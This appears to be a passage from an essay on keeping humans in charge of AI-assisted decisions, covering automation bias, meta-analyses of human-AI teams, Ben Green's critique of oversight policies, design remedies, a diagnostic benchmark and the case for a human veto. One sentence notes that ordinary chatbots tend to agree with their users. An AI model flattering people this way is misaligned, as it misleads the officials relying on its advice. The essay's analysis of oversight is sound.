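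An accurate simulation can still serve a harmful purpose, a danger that the conditions also address but the other checks miss. Luo and colleagues imagine a simulation of how immigrants respond to government policies. One government could use it to improve access to housing and healthcare, and another to plan deportations. The estimates might be equally good for both, so testing the model would reveal nothing wrong. A public record of who commissioned the simulation and which outcomes they wanted measured would give immigrants and their lawyers something specific to challenge.

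## Whether the person who decides still exercises judgement

Publishing a simulation's assumptions helps only if the person who decides reads them and could decide differently as a result. The case for tool AI depends on the same condition. If councillors approve whatever policy the program ranks first, such as a vehicle ban, the program has in effect chosen it, even though the councillors formally voted.

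### Following bad advice and ignoring good advice

Automation bias, or undue trust in a machine's advice, leads to two kinds of error, according to *Trusting the Tool* (2026). A doctor makes an error of commission by prescribing the wrong drug because a program suggested it, and an error of omission by missing a fracture because the program didn't mark it. The paper applies research on people to AI programs that look for security flaws.

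In 2010 the psychologists Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed studies from aviation, medicine and the military, and traced over-reliance to how people divide their attention, according to *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026). Someone with several jobs to do will reasonably spend less time checking a system that is nearly always right, so over-reliance is not mainly due to laziness.

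People also ignore good advice, often because of false alarms. Suppose 10 of 1,000 patients have a dangerous infection, and a program flags nine of them along with 5% of the healthy ones. Only nine of the program's 58 or so alarms are real. A nurse who learns that most alarms are false may start to dismiss them all, including the nine real ones.

*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) measured how often AI advice changed pathologists' minds. The pathologists estimated whether more than a quarter of the cells in a tissue sample were cancerous, then saw an AI estimate and could revise their own. They switched to the AI's side of the threshold in only 67 of 560 assessments. The switch corrected a mistake in 29 of these cases and replaced a right answer with a wrong one in 38. Time pressure left the number of switches from right to wrong about the same but made the resulting errors larger.

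The pathologists mostly kept to their own view, so they were not simply approving the AI's advice. But their few changes of mind did slightly more harm than good. *AI Consilium* (2026), a test of AI second opinions in medicine, cites a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate. Showing the clinicians visual explanations of the AI's reasoning did not eliminate the effect.

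### How people with AI compare with either alone

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments, published between 2020 and mid-2023, that tested people alone, AI alone and the two together. In more than 95% of the human-AI arrangements, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input, as tool AI requires.

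People working with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse by 0.23 than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. Compared with the better of the two, the combination did worse by 0.27 in decision tasks, where people choose from a fixed set of options. It did better by 0.19 in tasks such as writing or drawing, but that gain could be due to chance.

The result depended heavily on whether people or the AI did better alone. The combination beat both by 0.46 when people were better, but fell short of the AI alone by 0.54 when the AI was better. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to trust their own opinion.

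Two tasks from a single study they cite fit this explanation. Let a be the AI's accuracy, h the person's, and s the share of disputed cases in which the person sides with the right answer. A disputed case here is one that only the person or only the AI would have got right alone. If their errors are independent, their accuracy together is

ah + s[a(1 − h) + h(1 − a)].

The last two columns of the table use this formula to give the s that people needed to match the better of the two, and the s that their actual results imply.

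| Task | AI alone | People alone | People with AI | s needed | s implied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% | 69% | 60% |
| Identifying birds | 73% | 81% | 90% | 61% | 86% |

People judging hotel reviews did better than chance at deciding whom to believe, but not by enough to justify overruling the AI as often as they did.

These experiments mostly involved older kinds of AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the exercise for generative AI, using AI agents to find and read the papers. Across 420 papers, people with AI did better than people alone by 0.53. In experiments that also tested the AI alone, the combination did worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI, by 0.35. The researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage themselves, so some errors probably remain, but the pattern is much the same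 in two almost entirely separate sets of studies.

Trials with doctors have had similar results. *AI Consilium* describes a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues in which AI improved doctors' diagnoses whether they consulted it before or after forming their own opinion. In neither case did doctors using AI clearly outperform the AI alone.

### Green's case against human oversight

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Ben Green, who studies algorithmic fairness at the University of Michigan, surveys 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. He argues that people cannot do what the policies ask of them, and that the policies therefore legitimise tools that governments should not be using. An agency can buy a faulty program for detecting benefit fraud, assign a caseworker to review its output, and call the program safe.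 If the program then harms someone, the agency and the vendor can blame the caseworker.

Working conditions can make it harder for overseers to exercise judgement. Green told the Financial Times that they are often "on a tight schedule" with many cases to review (Hindi, 2025, *Can having a human reviewer make algorithms fairer?*). A caseworker with 60 files to clear in an eight-hour day has eight minutes for each. The EU AI Act will require overseers to be aware of automation bias, but this awareness does not give them more time to review each case.

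Green would require an agency, before adopting an algorithm, to justify using one at all and to show evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public would then review the justification, and the agency could go ahead only with democratic approval.

An agency could gather some of this evidence cheaply by slipping 50 deliberately wrong recommendations into a caseworker's files and withdrawing them before they affect anyone. If the caseworker catches five, the true detection rate for errors of that kind is probably between 3% and 22%, far too low to count as a safeguard. The caseworker's approval rate would be a worse measure, because someone who perfectly checks a 98%-accurate program will approve 98% of its recommendations, only two percentage points fewer than someone who approves everything unread.

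The experiments only partly support Green's first claim. They show that people seldom improve on an algorithm that outperforms them, but often do when they have knowledge the program lacks. The second claim does not necessarily follow, because a government could respond to weak oversight by improving it. Whether Green is right in practice depends on whether anyone knows how to improve oversight.

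### Designs that help people think

The best reply to Green is that most experiments gave people little chance to learn when to trust the AI. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis. In a typical experiment, people made 30 decisions in one session, without practice, and never found out which were right. Only ten papers included conditions in which people received that feedback.

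Feedback seemed to matter most when the AI also explained its advice. With both, people and AI together beat the better of the two working alone by 0.30, although the margin of error included zero. With explanations but no feedback, they did worse than the better of the two by 0.31. If people can't find out whether the advice was right, an explanation may only make it more convincing. None of the experiments varied feedback by design, so Berger and colleagues call for trials that do.

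A tax office can use this result more easily than a finance ministry can. Tax staff will know within weeks whether a reminder letter worked, but a minister may never learn what a rejected pension reform would have done. Ministers could practise on past reforms with known outcomes, but this would help only if the next reform resembled the past ones.

Another approach is to have people commit to a view before they see the AI's. *Trusting the Tool* cites research in which this reduced over-reliance. It does not eliminate the problem, since the pathologists had committed to an estimate and still abandoned 38 right answers. But it does create a record of what people thought beforehand, which an agency needs to learn whether the advice helps.

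A tool can also present the case against its own proposal. This might help officials who consult ordinary chatbots, which tend to agree with their users, as the one in the lottery experiment did. But reasons help only if the reader can check them. Explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the answer is much easier than working it out, and can otherwise increase it, according to research cited in *Trusting the Tool*. A councillor can easily check that a cost of £1,000 for each of 30,000 owners comes to £30m, but not whether the traffic model is sound.

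*Human-Simulation Interaction* (Chen, 2026) proposes a larger change for policy simulation. Chen argues that chatbots have taught people to treat a simulation as a crystal ball, whose answer they either believe or don't. Older simulations let people change the rules and see what happened. In the economist Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, simulated residents move if too few of their neighbours are like them. Users who vary this threshold discover that even a mild preference can produce a sharply divided city. They learn how a mechanism works, although the model doesn't predict what will happen in any real city.

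The council could use its vehicle simulation in this way. Each councillor could guess what matters most instead of asking which ban is better, then raise the weight on low-income owners' losses and see the ranking reverse at 1.28. They could then change how many owners switch to the bus. The university emergency team found in much the same way that the positions of its volunteers hardly mattered.

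This is harder when language models play the simulated people, because nobody wrote down the rules for how those people behave. Chen's paper contains no experiment, and Chen acknowledges that exploring can produce false confidence as easily as insight. The paper cites a study by Stadler and colleagues in which asking a language model questions led to shallower reasoning even when the answers were accurate. That is a reason to compare exploration with ordinary questions and answers, using officials who are making real decisions.

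The final option is to divide the work. *AutoAnalysis* found better results where people and AI handled separate parts of a task than where both did the whole task. Something else could explain the difference, but dividing the work suits policy decisions well. A program can estimate how many deaths each ban would avoid, while the council sets the weights.

### When the AI is better than the person

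Better designs may not be enough if the AI is far more accurate than its user. In October 2026 Microsoft published a study in *Science* that compared its diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, with generalist physicians. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), an earlier report on the project, describes the test, which uses 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The doctor or AI starts with two or three sentences about a patient, then asks questions and orders tests. A language model with access to the full file reveals only the findings requested, and supplies plausible results for tests the real patient never had. A diagnosis counts as correct if it would lead to largely the same treatment as the published one.

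EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports that MAI-DxO diagnosed 83% of these cases correctly, compared with 36% for physicians who could use textbooks and online references and 22% for those who could not. On more typical emergency cases, the AI scored 80% and physicians 47%. Each physician worked alone, although in a hospital they could ask a specialist. The test used written cases, so it doesn't show whether patients would do better. Microsoft plans a hospital study in Boston.

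If a physician with 36% accuracy has the final say over an AI with 83%, and their errors are independent, only the AI is right in 53% of cases and only the physician in 6%. The physician must choose the right answer in about 90% of these cases to keep the final accuracy from falling below 83%. Choosing correctly in 80% of them would lower it to 77%, and choosing correctly every time would raise it only to 89%. In reality, both probably fail on many of the same hard cases, which would leave even less to gain.

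In forecasting, by contrast, neither people nor AI is clearly ahead. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Wilson (2026) compared ten professional forecasters with the ten best AI forecasting programs on Metaculus, a forecasting site. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, which could easily be chance. A year earlier they had led by about 20 points. Four of the ten professionals each still beat every program. The forecaster Robert de Neufville, who works with an AI forecasting company, also described the two as close in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026).

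When people and AI are about equally good at forecasting, averaging their forecasts can work better than letting either one overrule the other. If each forecast has a typical error of 10 points and the errors are independent, the average has a typical error of about 7. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the average's typical error is nearly 9. Berger and colleagues note that studies often find gains from combining independent judgements. But the forecasts need to be similarly good. A team of all 274 programs on Metaculus scored 12 points below the professionals, whereas the best ten nearly matched them.

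Averaging also requires people who can still forecast without help, and relying on AI may weaken that ability. The evidence for this is suggestive at best. *Trusting the Tool* cites work in which people given fluent AI assistance felt they understood a subject well when they had learned the least. That work is about learning something new rather than losing an old skill, and *AutoAnalysis* states that its results do not settle whether people keep their skills. A hospital could test this by having doctors diagnose one case in ten without AI and tracking their accuracy on those cases over several years. The unaided cases would also give the doctors practice.

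### What a veto is for

If a person's veto makes decisions less accurate, it needs another justification. On questions of fact, such as which disease a patient has, the best one is insurance against rare, large failures. Suppose a reviewer checks an AI's decisions on 1,000 benefit claims a month, correcting 10 errors but overturning 30 correct decisions. If each error costs £500, the review costs £10,000 a month in extra mistakes. But a corrupted data file could make all 1,000 decisions wrong, at a cost of £500,000. The review is worth having if there is more than a 2% chance each month that such a failure will happen and the reviewer will notice it.

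The agency could probably get the same protection without the extra mistakes. Someone could check a sample of claims each day and have the power to halt the system, but not to change individual decisions. A claimant who thinks a decision is wrong could still appeal to a person, who would then have time to look at the case properly. This would break a strict rule limiting AI to decision support, but claimants might well be better off.

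Answers to questions of value can't be scored for accuracy, whereas all the experiments described here used tasks in which the researchers could say which answer was better. A program might estimate the deaths avoided under each vehicle ban better than anyone on the council, but a councillor who gives low-income owners' losses a weight of 2 has not made an error that the program could correct. Similarly, an accurate diagnosis doesn't determine whether a patient should accept a painful operation for perhaps another year of life.

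There are reasons for a council to choose the weights itself, even if a program could predict what residents want better than councillors do. People often change their minds after hearing other people's reasons, and they don't get that chance if a program forecasts their decision instead. Residents can also hold a council to account in a way they can't with a forecast, because the council must defend the weights in public and can lose the next election over them.

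Accountability does not require a person to approve every decision. A caseworker with eight minutes per file has too little control to bear much of the blame. The minister who chose the system, set its rules and decided how closely to monitor it has far more control, so it makes sense to hold the minister responsible even for decisions that no official saw.

The right to govern oneself can justify a veto even when using it leads to worse results. A competent adult may refuse an operation that every doctor and AI recommends, and citizens keep the vote however badly they predict the economy. People who value democracy only for its results will find this argument less persuasive as AI gets better at predicting those results. Anyone who thinks people have a claim to make their own laws can accept some loss of accuracy.

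Self-government is a strong reason for elected people to choose the goals, the weights and the limits on what a system may do, but a weak reason for having an official approve each result, as supporters of tool AI might want. When a caseworker overrules a program, the claimant is no more self-governing, because an official has decided instead of a machine. The council's right to choose a ban also does not entitle it to ignore a sound estimate of how many residents will die.
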